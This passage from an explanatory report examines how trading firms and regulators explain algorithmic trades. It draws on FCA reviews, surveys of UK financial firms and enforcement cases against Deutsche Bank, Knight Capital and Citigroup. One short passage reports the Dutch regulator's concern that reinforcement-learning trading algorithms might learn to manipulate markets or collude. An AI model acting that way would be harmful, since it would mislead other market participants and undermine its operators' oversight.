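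Interviews also record only what people say they do. The hedge fund developer gave one side of the disagreement over the vetoed model, and senior management may have had reasons it did not share with him. When 12 of 45 people mention overfitting, the other 33 may worry about it too. The researchers could not read the firms' source code, so they relied largely on staff to explain what a model did and how well anyone understood it. They also promised their informants anonymity, so they cannot publish the transcripts for others to examine.

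The largest gap in the fieldwork, for explaining execution, is in what researchers have chosen to study. A researcher could sit with a broker's staff while they answer a client's complaint about one parent order, and note which logs they open, whom they call and when they stop looking. This would show whether the preference for models that people can understand extends to schedules and routers, or applies only to deciding what to buy.

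## Supervisory reviews and surveys of what firms understand

Regulators can require a trading firm to give them access, while researchers need the firm's permission. For its review of algorithmic trading, published in August 2025, the FCA read firms' internal documents and met the firms to discuss them. Surveys of banks and investors cover far more organisations, but they mostly record what people say about their own firm.

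### The FCA's review of ten trading firms

The FCA chose ten principal trading firms of various sizes, all of which trade with their own money. Its staff first read each firm's latest self-assessment against RTS 6, its validation report and the supporting documents. They checked whether the firm had covered every part of the standard, how good the assessment was, and what evidence supported its conclusions. They then requested data and held meetings about areas that needed a closer look.

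The findings on compliance staff are the most relevant to explaining trades. They must have at least a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work. At some firms, compliance staff had very strong technical knowledge and challenged developers before an algorithm went live. At others, they knew too little to challenge how the algorithms traded, or had a weak understanding of the controls. Suppose an algorithm places and cancels a burst of small orders before each purchase, and its developer says this is to find out how many shares are on offer. A compliance officer who can't follow the code has to take the developer's word for it, so nobody independent has checked the explanation.

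Some firms that used other companies' algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them. Firms that bought algorithms also relied on the supplier's simulation tests. Most of the ten firms used their own algorithms, so this finding may come from very few firms. It would matter more for investment funds, which often trade through algorithms that a broker or software company wrote.

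Some firms had not documented who was responsible for pre-trade and post-trade controls, such as a limit that blocks an oversized order before it leaves the firm. If such a limit stops an order, a developer who searches the algorithm for the reason will find nothing wrong, and then has to find out who set the limit and why.

Much of the review is favourable. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and most kept complete inventories of their algorithms. Firms released new algorithms slowly, and the FCA praised the use of small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many inventories listed each algorithm's owner, markets and permitted users, and described in words how it was meant to behave. A description written before a trade is useful because nobody can adjust it to fit the result. If an algorithm was meant to buy only when the spread was narrow but bought when it was wide, the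 firm knows there is something to explain, although the description doesn't show what went wrong.

Most firms had also defined what counts as a material change to an algorithm. Some looked for changes that staff had wrongly treated as minor, and some had a senior manager approve every change. But other firms had not clearly documented their definition. At such a firm, a developer might lower the 2,000-share threshold without recording the reason.

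The FCA's previous review, in February 2018, called for better documentation of development and testing, and for more attention to conduct risks, such as the risk that an algorithm misleads the market. The FCA found both problems again in 2025. Some firms tested their algorithms without a written testing policy, and some considered conduct risks more thoroughly after trading than during testing. The FCA does not say whether the two reviews covered the same firms, so the repeated findings don't show that any particular firm failed to improve. It also found that self-assessments had improved since 2018.

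The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, adds that the regulator used attestations with two of the firms. An attestation is a formal statement, normally from a senior manager, that the firm has done or will do what the FCA asked. The reply does not name the firms or say what they had to fix.

The review otherwise gives few numbers. It refers to "some", "many" or "most" firms, which makes it hard to judge how common a weakness is. Even exact counts would not help much, because the sample was only ten firms. If three of ten randomly chosen firms had weak compliance staff, the true proportion across the industry could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and the FCA did not say that it chose its ten at random.

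These firms also have no clients. The review can show whether a firm has documented its algorithms and controls for a regulator, but it gives almost no evidence of whether a broker could tell a fund why it paid 50.06 for 400 shares.

### Machine learning at trading firms

The FCA's published findings do not mention machine learning. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, studied its use in trading algorithms in 2023. The two main risks it identified were that firms could not explain the algorithms and that other traders could manipulate them.

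In its summary of the study, the AFM describes models that continually predict the price from the state of the order book. A trading algorithm then acts on the prediction. The models usually use hundreds or thousands of features (measures such as the ratio of purchases to sales), many of which are variations of the same thing. Each feature has a weight that the firm regularly updates.

A model's prediction can be hard to explain even when the firm can see every weight. Suppose a model adds up 1,000 weighted features and predicts a rise of 0.8 basis points. The firm can print all 1,000 contributions, but if 40 of the features measure buying pressure in slightly different ways, changing any one of them would hardly affect the prediction. The firm could group the 40 and report that buying pressure contributed 0.5 of the 0.8 basis points. That is easier to understand, but it depends on how the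 firm chose the groups and may no longer be true after the next update.

The two risks are connected. A trader who guesses that a firm's model reacts to buying pressure can place false buy orders to mislead it, and the firm will find this harder to notice if it does not know what its model relies on.

The AFM's study mostly concerned predictions, but some firms told the regulator they might soon use reinforcement learning in the algorithms that act on those predictions. The AFM wanted to monitor this use closely because such models have a lot of freedom in choosing their actions, and research suggested they might learn to manipulate markets or collude. In 2018, JPMorgan had already described a learned system for placing orders.

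### What financial firms say about the AI they use

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presents a survey, conducted with the FCA, that received 118 responses. JD Supra's *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey* reports that 34 per cent of firms claimed a "complete understanding" of the AI technology they used and 46 per cent only a "partial understanding", although 81 per cent used some method of explaining their models. If all three figures refer to the same group of firms, at least 47 per cent used such a method without claiming complete understanding.

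That attitude seems sensible, given how easily feature attribution can mislead. But it is hard to know what firms meant by their answers. One firm might claim complete understanding because its engineers know how neural networks work in general. Another, with an identical network, might choose "partial" because it cannot explain individual outputs. The second firm would look worse in the survey only because it applied a stricter standard.

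The fourth survey in the series is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Participation was voluntary (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), so firms with poor oversight could choose not to respond. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded, but most of the detailed results come from the 105 that completed the full survey. *AI In Financial Services* advises caution in comparing these results with 2024 because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed.

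Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, and 24 per cent did so for systems from outside suppliers. These figures describe what firms rely on, so they do not update the 34 and 46 per cent from 2024, but they are consistent with the FCA's finding about bought-in algorithms.

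Suppliers provided 39 per cent of all the AI systems that firms reported, but 53 per cent of those that firms considered highly material. For these highly material supplier systems, 81 per cent of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts, according to Legal 500. The firm still depends on the supplier to find out why a system failed, even when a contract establishes who pays for the failure.

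The survey's figures on AI agents could understate how much trading is automated. Although 80 per cent of firms had deployed agents, only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy, and fewer than 10 per cent used or planned to use agents for tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. But ordinary execution algorithms already trade without a person approving each child order. Respondents presumably took "agents" to mean newer systems built on language models, so a bank whose algorithms send thousands of orders an hour could truthfully report that no agent executes its trades.

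FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries for research with SAS and Microsoft. Both sponsors have a commercial interest, since SAS sells risk and compliance software and Microsoft sells AI services. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents would accept a black box, a model with "little or no decision-making transparency", if it beat an explainable one on performance, returns or liquidity.

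This seems to conflict with the interviews in which traders and managers said they avoided models they could not understand. However, the question assumes that the opaque model is better. The hedge fund managers who vetoed their team's best model could not assume this, because they had only a backtest as evidence. Also, the survey was about credit, treasury and risk decisions, and a bank might think differently about orders it executes for clients.

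The two 2026 surveys also give different impressions of how well firms govern AI. In the FT Longitude survey, 82 per cent of banks lacked fully operational and embedded governance processes, while 94 per cent of respondents to the UK survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Both could be true of the same bank, because a firm can write a policy long before its staff consistently follow it. However, SAS benefits if banks believe their governance is inadequate, and asking whether processes are "fully operational" makes banks more likely to report that theirs fall short.

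The FCA published more specific observations in October 2026, though these covered AI across financial services and not just trading. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), some firms lacked formal processes for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. Some also assumed, without checking, that consumers would understand AI-generated text. One firm used AI to reword its replies to complaints and showed them to a sample of consumers, who found the new wording clearer. This directly tested whether people understood a text, which none of the survey questions above did, but it did not test whether the text gave the true reason for a decision.

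### What investors think of brokers' algorithms

Investors regularly rate their brokers' algorithms for the trade magazine The TRADE. In its *Algorithmic Trading Survey* (2026), 518 people submitted 1,987 ratings of 34 providers. The main results include only managers of long-only funds, which buy shares but do not bet on prices falling, and the published percentages suggest there were about 350 of these managers. They scored providers on 15 aspects of service, from 1 (very weak) to 7 (excellent), with 5 meaning "good".

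Of the aspects rated, "routing logic analysis" is the closest to explanation. Three of the brokers, BNP Paribas, Berenberg and Bernstein, scored 6.49, 6.30 and 5.86 for it, so their clients seem fairly content. The average across all aspects and providers was 5.94, down slightly from 6.00 in 2025. Every aspect except speed and cost declined, including routing logic analysis.

A client could give a high score for routing analysis because the broker sends a clear monthly table of venues and fill rates, even though the table would not show why 400 shares went to Exchange B at 11:14. The ratings also come only from current clients, and a fund that was dissatisfied with the broker's explanations may have left. The magazine gives the largest and most experienced users up to three times the weight of the smallest. Large clients can probably get more information from a broker, so the averages may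 overstate how much a small fund learns.

The survey also asked why investors use algorithms. "Data on venue/order routing logic or analysis" made up 4.69 per cent of the answers, compared with 3.77 per cent in 2025. The increase was among the largest, but the reason still ranked twelfth of thirteen. The percentages are shares of all answers, although the magazine appears to treat them as shares of traders when discussing the most popular reasons. If the average respondent chose seven reasons, for example, about a third of respondents would have chosen routing data.

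More trading now depends on these algorithms. The share of respondents who trade at least 80 per cent of their value through them rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in 2026. The most common type, used by 82 per cent of respondents, still aimed for the market's average price, although the magazine describes a decisive shift towards adaptive tools. These figures don't show how many client orders pass through learned models, because an algorithm can follow a familiar schedule and still use a learned model to price each child order.

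### Testing whether a firm can reconstruct a trade

None of these reviews or surveys describes choosing a past trade and asking the firm to reconstruct the decision. The FCA came closest by checking firms' claims against documents, but its published account describes governance and testing and includes no case of a firm explaining a particular order. CFA Institute's website suggests that investors ask a manager about one trade, which is closer to a direct test but relies on the investor's impression of the answer.

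A regulator could run a more rigorous version by picking child orders at random from the past year. For each order, the firm would replay the decision from its stored program and data, then name an input that would have changed the decision had it been different, and rerun the program to prove it.

This would require only 59 orders, chosen at random. If a firm could reconstruct only 95 per cent of its orders, its probability of reconstructing all 59 would be $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5 per cent. Success on all 59 would therefore be good evidence that a firm could explain at least 95 per cent of its decisions in this way. The test would take little work for a firm that already stores its programs and inputs, and would quickly reveal one that does not.

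Passing such a test would not show that the decisions were good for the client, or what a supplier's program did if the firm could not run it. The FCA could ask firms to take the test as part of its supervision, but a fund would usually need its broker to agree to it.

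## Case reports from enforcement actions and market breakdowns

Regulators sometimes make a firm reconstruct its trades, usually because something has gone badly wrong. Investigators can then demand code, logs and emails that no client would see, and they occasionally publish detailed accounts of what they found. The accounts of failures at Deutsche Bank, Knight Capital and Citigroup, and of the 2010 US flash crash, show how hard it can be even for insiders to work out what a trading system is doing.

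### Deutsche Bank's ranking model

Deutsche Bank's US brokerage sent many client orders through SuperX+, a smart order router that sent orders mainly to dark pools. The brokerage told clients that the router's "quantitative core" was a statistical model that ranked the pools. The SEC's order (2016), whose facts the bank admitted, describes how that model failed.

The model measured how far the price moved between an order's arrival at a venue and its execution there, then sorted the venues into tiers. An order marked "aggressive" could go to any venue, a "neutral" one to the top 80 per cent, and a "passive" one to the top 60 per cent. The router also scored each venue on how often it had filled past orders. When an order was too small to divide among all eligible venues, the router first tried those with the best fill scores. For example, it might split a passive order for 500 shares among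 the top five. The bank intended to recalculate both sets of scores about once a quarter, so it should have been able to tell any client why 100 shares had gone to a particular pool.

In 2011, the bank began moving to a new trading platform. The model was supposed to use only orders that a client or trader had sent directly to the router, but a coding error during the move also let in orders from the bank's execution algorithms. By early 2012, these had made the input too large for the computer to process. The last complete update of the model's scores was on 20 December 2011. An attempt in March 2012 produced new scores for only one of 27 venues. On 19 February 2013, staff updated most of the scores by running the data in batches, but two attempts later that year failed.

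The error could stay hidden because the router looked up scores in a stored table and could keep using old scores without a working model. Clients still received fills, which did not show how old the ranking was. The router sent out more than 452 million orders between January 2012 and February 2013, nearly all of them while it was using the December 2011 scores.

During those months the bank also connected seven new venues. It had no history for them, so staff copied the scores of existing venues they thought were similar. One venue that joined in May 2012 received the high fill scores of a much larger dark pool. It turned out to fill far fewer orders, but because staff had guessed its scores, it was one of the first places the router tried with small orders for nine months.

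The February 2013 update put the bank's own dark pool, SuperX, in the lowest tier, which would have stopped it from receiving neutral and passive orders. Staff did not know the reason but believed it was a mistake, so they moved SuperX to the top tier by hand and left the other venues' rankings unchanged. The same coding error had placed at least two outside pools in higher tiers than it should have, and over the next year the router wrongly sent those pools 3.6 million orders. That is less than half a per cent of the 816 million orders it handled in that period, and the SEC does not estimate how much the misrouting cost clients.

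Staff were right about SuperX, which would have been in the top tier without the coding error, according to an analysis the bank commissioned during the investigation. But nobody could have known this in February 2013, and the bank did not look for the cause until July 2014. Because staff questioned only the result that hurt the bank's own pool, the errors that favoured the two outside pools stayed in place.

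The SEC's order does not name individuals, so it shows what the bank knew more clearly than who made the decisions. The staff who ran the updates could see them fail. The New York Attorney General's *Deutsche Bank Will Pay $37 Million Penalty For Fraudulent Order Routing Practices* (2016) adds that the bank knew about the problem for over a year without addressing it. In February 2014 the bank replaced the model with one that measured how the price moved in the 20 milliseconds after a trade, without having found the fault in the old one. It kept the manual override of SuperX's ranking on top of the new model for another five months. Clients knew none of this because the bank kept describing the model as if it were running normally. According to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Settles Charges of Misleading Clients About Order Router* (2016), the bank paid $37 million, split equally between the SEC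 and New York.

An exact replay of the router would not have exposed the problem. With the stored table for June 2012, the router would have sent the same 100 shares to the same pool, and the replay would have confirmed that it followed its ranking. An investigator would also have had to check when the table was last calculated and from what data.

A later case against the bank concerned a routing rule that its staff understood. FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent* (2022), a settlement in which the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes another of the bank's routers, which from January 2014 to May 2019 tried SuperX by default before sending an order to an exchange. The bank had told clients about this default, and they could opt out.

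Reports to the bank's best execution committee showed that SuperX filled between 12 and 32 per cent of the orders that this router sent there, compared with more than 90 per cent at exchanges. The comparison is a little unfair to SuperX, because an order that fails there can still trade on an exchange a moment later. A memorandum from about March 2016 provided better evidence by comparing orders sent to SuperX first with orders that were not. Those sent to SuperX first had lower fill rates, possibly because of the delay. The committee did not consider changing the rule. It also had access to 16 monthly reports in which the bank's own model ranked other dark pools above SuperX, although SuperX+ sent more orders to SuperX than to any other pool for part of the period. FINRA fined the bank $2 million.

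The bank could have traced any of these orders to the line of code that sent it to SuperX, but it could not justify that line because it had never seriously compared it with an alternative.

### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading for itself and its customers made up about a tenth of the volume in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router ran a program that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. This left Knight with billions of dollars of unwanted shares within 45 minutes, and it eventually lost over $460 million on them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

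The old program, Power Peg, divided parent orders into child orders, counted the shares that had traded, and stopped when the count reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the router's servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the program could no longer detect when a parent order had been filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and Power Peg bought them 100 at a time, it should have stopped after ten fills, but it would have kept sending orders until somebody intervened.

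In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order scheme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg from all eight servers, which would have made the reuse harmless, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. The flag would now trigger the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

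The first sign was a series of automated emails. An internal system sent 97 of them to a group of staff between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30. They mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who did open one might not have recognised the name of a program that had been idle since 2003, and "disabled" could have sounded reassuring.

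When trading began, the eighth server started sending child orders without stopping. Over the next 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 small parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", which held positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled parent order. Because of this mix, staff could see that something was wrong but could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any trading. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alert, and its figures became inaccurate when volume was high.

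Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. The firm therefore already had the most useful clue, that the router was still buying for completed orders. The SEC notes that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

The technology team looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, it removed the new code from the seven servers. This was reasonable, since the code and the trouble had appeared on the same morning. But those servers had been working correctly, and without the new code, the flag on incoming orders started Power Peg on them too. The team had correctly connected the trouble to the new release but misunderstood the mechanism, so its attempted fix spread the problem.

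It is unclear how much this mistake cost, because the SEC does not say when in the 45 minutes the team removed the code or how many of the trades came afterward. The eventual loss averaged about $170,000 a second over the whole period. Knight had no written procedure for when its engineers should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The case strongly supports the practitioners' argument for limits that work without an explanation, because an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have ended the trading before anyone had a theory about the cause.

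Knight's trading also affected people with no connection to the firm. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the volume. A fund whose algorithm was buying one of those stocks that morning could have checked every record in its own execution chain without finding out why it got a bad price.

Knight publicly blamed a software installation the next day. The SEC published its account more than 14 months later and announced a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). The order also describes an earlier mistake that Knight had understood much better. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight correctly identified the cause, but it changed only the system involved and did not ask whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake, so the explanation did little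 to prevent the next failure.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and recovered almost as fast. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion of market value. Staff at the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, investigated the crash. They released preliminary findings after twelve days, according to the CFTC (2010). Their final report is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

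The event began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Futures trading was easier to reconstruct than share trading because the E-mini traded on a single exchange, whose records identified each account. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported from the preliminary findings that about 250 firms had traded the contract between 2:00 and 3:00 pm. One of them had sold but not bought between 2:32 and 2:51. Shares traded on many exchanges and dark pools that had no common record, which was one reason for building CAT. The staff also had to interview firms, because they could tell from trading records that buyers had disappeared but not why. They learned that many automated systems had paused when prices moved too far, so people had to decide whether to continue.

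The firm that only sold was a fund manager, which Mother Jones (2010) and others named as Waddell & Reed. It wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* lists other ways it could have sold them, such as making one block trade or having a broker manage the order. Instead it used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

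Under this rule, the order could finish only after about 833,000 contracts had traded. That takes five hours at 2,800 contracts a minute, but at 42,000 a minute it takes 20 minutes, which is how long the sale lasted. In *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, Posner's summary of press coverage gives five hours as the usual time for a sale of this size. The official report itself compared the sale with one earlier sale in which the same firm had combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time.

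The rule was dangerous because it treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. According to the official report, high-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that other traders exchange $B$ contracts a minute whatever the algorithm does, and that each contract it sells leads fast traders to resell $m$ more among themselves. Volume in minute $t$ is then

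$$V_t = B + 0.09\,(1+m)\,V_{t-1}$$

If $m$ stays constant and is not too large, volume settles at

$$V = \frac{B}{1-0.09\,(1+m)}$$

With no reselling, volume is about 10 per cent higher than it would have been without the algorithm. When $m$ is 5, volume and the algorithm's selling speed both more than double. If $m$ is above about 10.1, volume never settles and the selling keeps accelerating. Fast traders in the real market did not resell at a constant rate, but the model shows how a rule that seems cautious on a normal day can stop limiting the speed of selling when traders pass the same contracts around.

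The algorithm's strategy can be explained in one sentence, but the fall in prices is much harder to explain. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote when the report was released that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). He pointed to bad economic news from Europe, high volatility and a shortage of buyers before the large sale began. The exchange that ran the E-mini also objected to the emphasis on the sale, which made up less than 9 per cent of volume while it lasted. It said the firm had sold more than half of the contracts while the market was rising again.

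This last point matches the official report, which found that the algorithm had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time the E-mini reached its low, shortly after 2:45. The regulators and the exchange largely accepted the same record of the algorithm's trades but disagreed about what it implied. Selling 35,000 contracts into a nervous market could well have started the fall, even if selling the other 40,000 did no harm.

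Later research added detail but did not settle what caused the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified each account in the E-mini and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This makes it less plausible that a sudden change in their behaviour set off the crash. It is consistent with the regulators' account, since firms trading as usual can still pass contracts rapidly among themselves.

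In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to it. Sarao had used a program that placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and kept moving them so that they would not trade. This is a form of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others while intending to cancel them. The CFTC said the orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up between 20 and 29 per cent of all the sell orders displayed in the E-mini.

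The official report of 2010 does not mention Sarao. The investigators may have missed him because, according to FOW, they paid particular attention to the ten largest holders of positions on each side. A search that begins with large positions will find a firm that sells 75,000 contracts, but it can easily overlook a trader whose most important orders were never executed.

The evidence that Sarao caused the crash is weak. When he switched off his program, the large sale had been running for eight minutes and the low was still about five minutes away. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) studied the exchange's detailed message records in another paper called *The Flash Crash* and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They put more weight on market conditions and how the large sale was carried out. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016,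 so no trial tested the claim that he caused the crash.

Deciding between these accounts would require knowing how the market would have moved without Sarao's orders, or without the large sale. Replaying a single client order is limited by the same problem, but here hundreds of firms were reacting to one another. The prosecution added a plausible contributing cause and exposed a gap in the first investigation, but it did not replace the regulators' 2010 explanation.

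### Citigroup's basket order

On 2 May 2022, a London trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, adds four years of background.

The trader was hedging a client's trade in an index future and needed a basket of shares that matched the European part of the index. A spreadsheet tool the desk could use for this was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly in the bank's order management system. The system accepted either a value in dollars or a quantity of index units. The trader meant to enter $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to about $444 billion.

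The trader then checked the size in a field that normally multiplied the quantity by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the system used a default price of minus 1 and displayed minus 58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Several other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with a single click. One of them should have flagged the basket's total value, which was far above the warning's $100 million threshold, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the value. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, the value left after the hard blocks had removed some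 of the orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA's figures show what happened to the rest of the basket:

| What happened | Number of orders | Value, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Created by the mistaken entry | 349 | 444 |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order management system | 58 | 248 |
| Rejected by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | 7 |
| Suspended by that system after trading began | 242 | 163 |
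| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | 24.6 |
| Sold | parts of 283 orders | 1.4 |

The execution algorithm aimed for the market's average price over the day, and the FCA notes that it performed as the bank expected. Its slow pace probably limited the damage, because in just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion that had reached it. Even so, at its average pace it passed the intended $58 million after about 35 seconds. Saying that the algorithm followed its schedule would correctly explain what caused each child order, but not why the bank should not have sent it.

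The bank's own monitoring did not find that reason either. The team that normally watched the algorithms for internal desks was on planned leave, so another desk was covering. That desk's monitoring tool showed 284 alerts about unusually large incoming orders within six seconds. European share prices then began to fall, and one index dropped just over 4 per cent in five minutes. The covering desk rang other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why, while its monitoring tool still showed the alerts about the bank's own orders. A second monitoring team, whose system filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts, emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the order ended and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

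The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while looking at a risk report for another reason. The trader expected to see a long position of about $1.1 billion but saw a short one of $800 million that was growing rapidly. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. The bank lost $48 million.

Several changes would have prevented or reduced the loss. The trader could have used the other field or read the final box, and a working data feed would have shown the true value in the field that the trader checked. The FCA and PRA put the most weight on the lack of a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none. This emphasis seems reasonable, since traders will always make some typing mistakes and a hard limit works even when nobody notices them. It also suits the regulators' purpose, which was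 to establish that the bank had broken rules about its controls.

One control shows how a setting can remain in place after the reason for it has gone. The system suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, the bank raised this threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made markets volatile. The increase was justified at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. If the threshold had still been 5 per cent, the system would have suspended more of the orders.

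The PRA describes three earlier incidents that are closer to ordinary execution problems. In one, in May 2018, the bank had to buy and sell the same block of shares for a client at the closing price, and the exchange rejected both orders as too large. The desk that handled rejections resent part of the purchase but did not see the rejected sale in time, partly because its monitoring tool did not show that the two orders were linked. In another, in November 2020, a software release applied a price limit meant for client orders to the bank's own baskets as well, and nobody told the trading desk. A trader noticed only because the orders were taking so long.

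In May 2021, the bank's router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in one share and produced over a million child orders before staff stopped it. The bank had earlier asked its technology team to switch off a check that duplicated one elsewhere. Because of a bug, switching it off also disabled the control against repeated orders and its alert, which would have shown staff what was wrong. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, about 12 minutes after the orders began if the rate was steady.

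The PRA also found that the bank tested its systems individually but not how an order moved through all of them. The 2018 and 2021 incidents show why testing the whole path matters, because each system's behaviour made sense on its own. According to Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*, the two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million, and the bank did not dispute the findings. Neither regulator claims that the order caused the fall in share prices, and the FCA says only that the two "coincided".

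### What four failures can say about ordinary trades

The time it took to publish an explanation varied a great deal:

| Event | Duration | Time to a published explanation | What was missing | Later contested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank, 2012–14 | About 26 months | Almost 5 years from the last complete update | Current scores, and any notice to clients that they were old | No, the bank admitted the facts |
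| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | 1 day for a brief statement, over 14 months for the SEC's account | A comparison of parent and child orders, and a rule for when to disconnect | No, though Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings |
| Flash crash, 2010 | About half an hour | 12 days for preliminary findings, 147 days for the full report | A common record of share orders, and attention to orders that never traded | Yes, by the exchange and researchers, and prosecutors added a cause |
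| Citigroup, 2022 | 14 minutes | Same day for a brief statement, just over 2 years for the regulators' accounts | A hard limit on the whole basket, and anyone who connected the alerts with the falling market | No, the bank settled |

The long delays partly reflect legal work. Deutsche Bank found its coding error 29 months before the SEC published anything about it, and Citigroup's trader understood the mistake within 15 minutes. The explanation still in dispute concerns how a whole market reacted, while the three accepted explanations mostly concern events inside one firm.

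Regulators publish cases because the losses were large or the firm broke a rule, so we cannot tell from these four cases how often firms struggle to explain a trade or which habits are dangerous. Staff at Knight and Citigroup missed or overrode warnings before the losses, but they may have done the same on hundreds of mornings when nothing happened. The PRA reports that Citigroup's traders often saw pop-ups caused by problems with market data. Researchers would also need records from uneventful days to judge whether clicking through those pop-ups was a serious risk.

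It is hard to say whether an ordinary trade would be easier or harder to explain than a failure. Investigators of a failure can start from an obvious error, since everyone agrees that the router should have stopped after 1,000 shares. Nobody knows what should have happened instead when the 400 shares were bought at 50.06. Investigators also have legal powers and years to work, while a fund asking about one fill has neither. But most trades do not depend on a missed server or a broken data feed, and a broker that has kept its inputs might explain one in minutes.

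The main programs in these cases followed rules that people had written, and none of the official accounts attributes the failure to machine learning. Deutsche Bank's ranking model came closest to machine learning because it calculated its scores from past orders, but it used a fixed statistical method. The difficulties came from old tables, forgotten code, and systems that did not pass on what they had recorded. A firm that used learned models would face all of these difficulties too, and it might lack an equivalent of the counting function that let the SEC explain why Knight's router kept buying.

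## Rules and court decisions on explaining automated trades

The law requires firms to show a good deal about their automated trades, even when nothing has obviously gone wrong. Clients can ask for proof that a broker followed its own policy, regulators can identify the algorithm behind an order, and compliance staff must broadly understand how the algorithms work. But none of the main rules in the EU, the UK, the US or India clearly entitles a client to learn what caused an individual child order. Courts have examined the reasons behind programs more closely, because some cases depend on what a programmer knew or intended.

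### What a client can ask a broker to prove

Article 27 of MiFID II requires a broker to take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result for its client, and UK rules impose the same duty. The broker must describe how it does this in an execution policy. A client can ask the broker to demonstrate that it followed the policy, including for a single order, which is the closest these rules come to a right to a justification.

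How much the client learns depends on the policy, which the broker writes. Suppose the broker writes that its router weighs price, cost, speed and the likelihood of execution. Sending 400 shares to Exchange B at 50.06 would fit that description under almost any routing rule. If the broker writes that the router picks the venue showing the most shares at the best price and ignores rebates, it has to produce the quantities on offer at 11:14, and a router that favours rebates would violate the policy. A broker can therefore make compliance easier to prove by writing a less specific policy.

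The duty also concerns the steps a broker takes, so a bad price is not in itself a breach. A broker that follows a client's specific instruction has met the duty for the part of the order the instruction covers. A fund that asked to stay close to the market's volume therefore has a weaker complaint when the algorithm pays the asking price to catch up.

US brokers owe a similar duty under FINRA's Rule 5310, which requires reasonable diligence in finding the best market for an order. A broker that does not check every order must review the quality of its executions at least once a quarter. The SEC proposed a best-execution rule of its own in December 2022 and withdrew it in June 2025.

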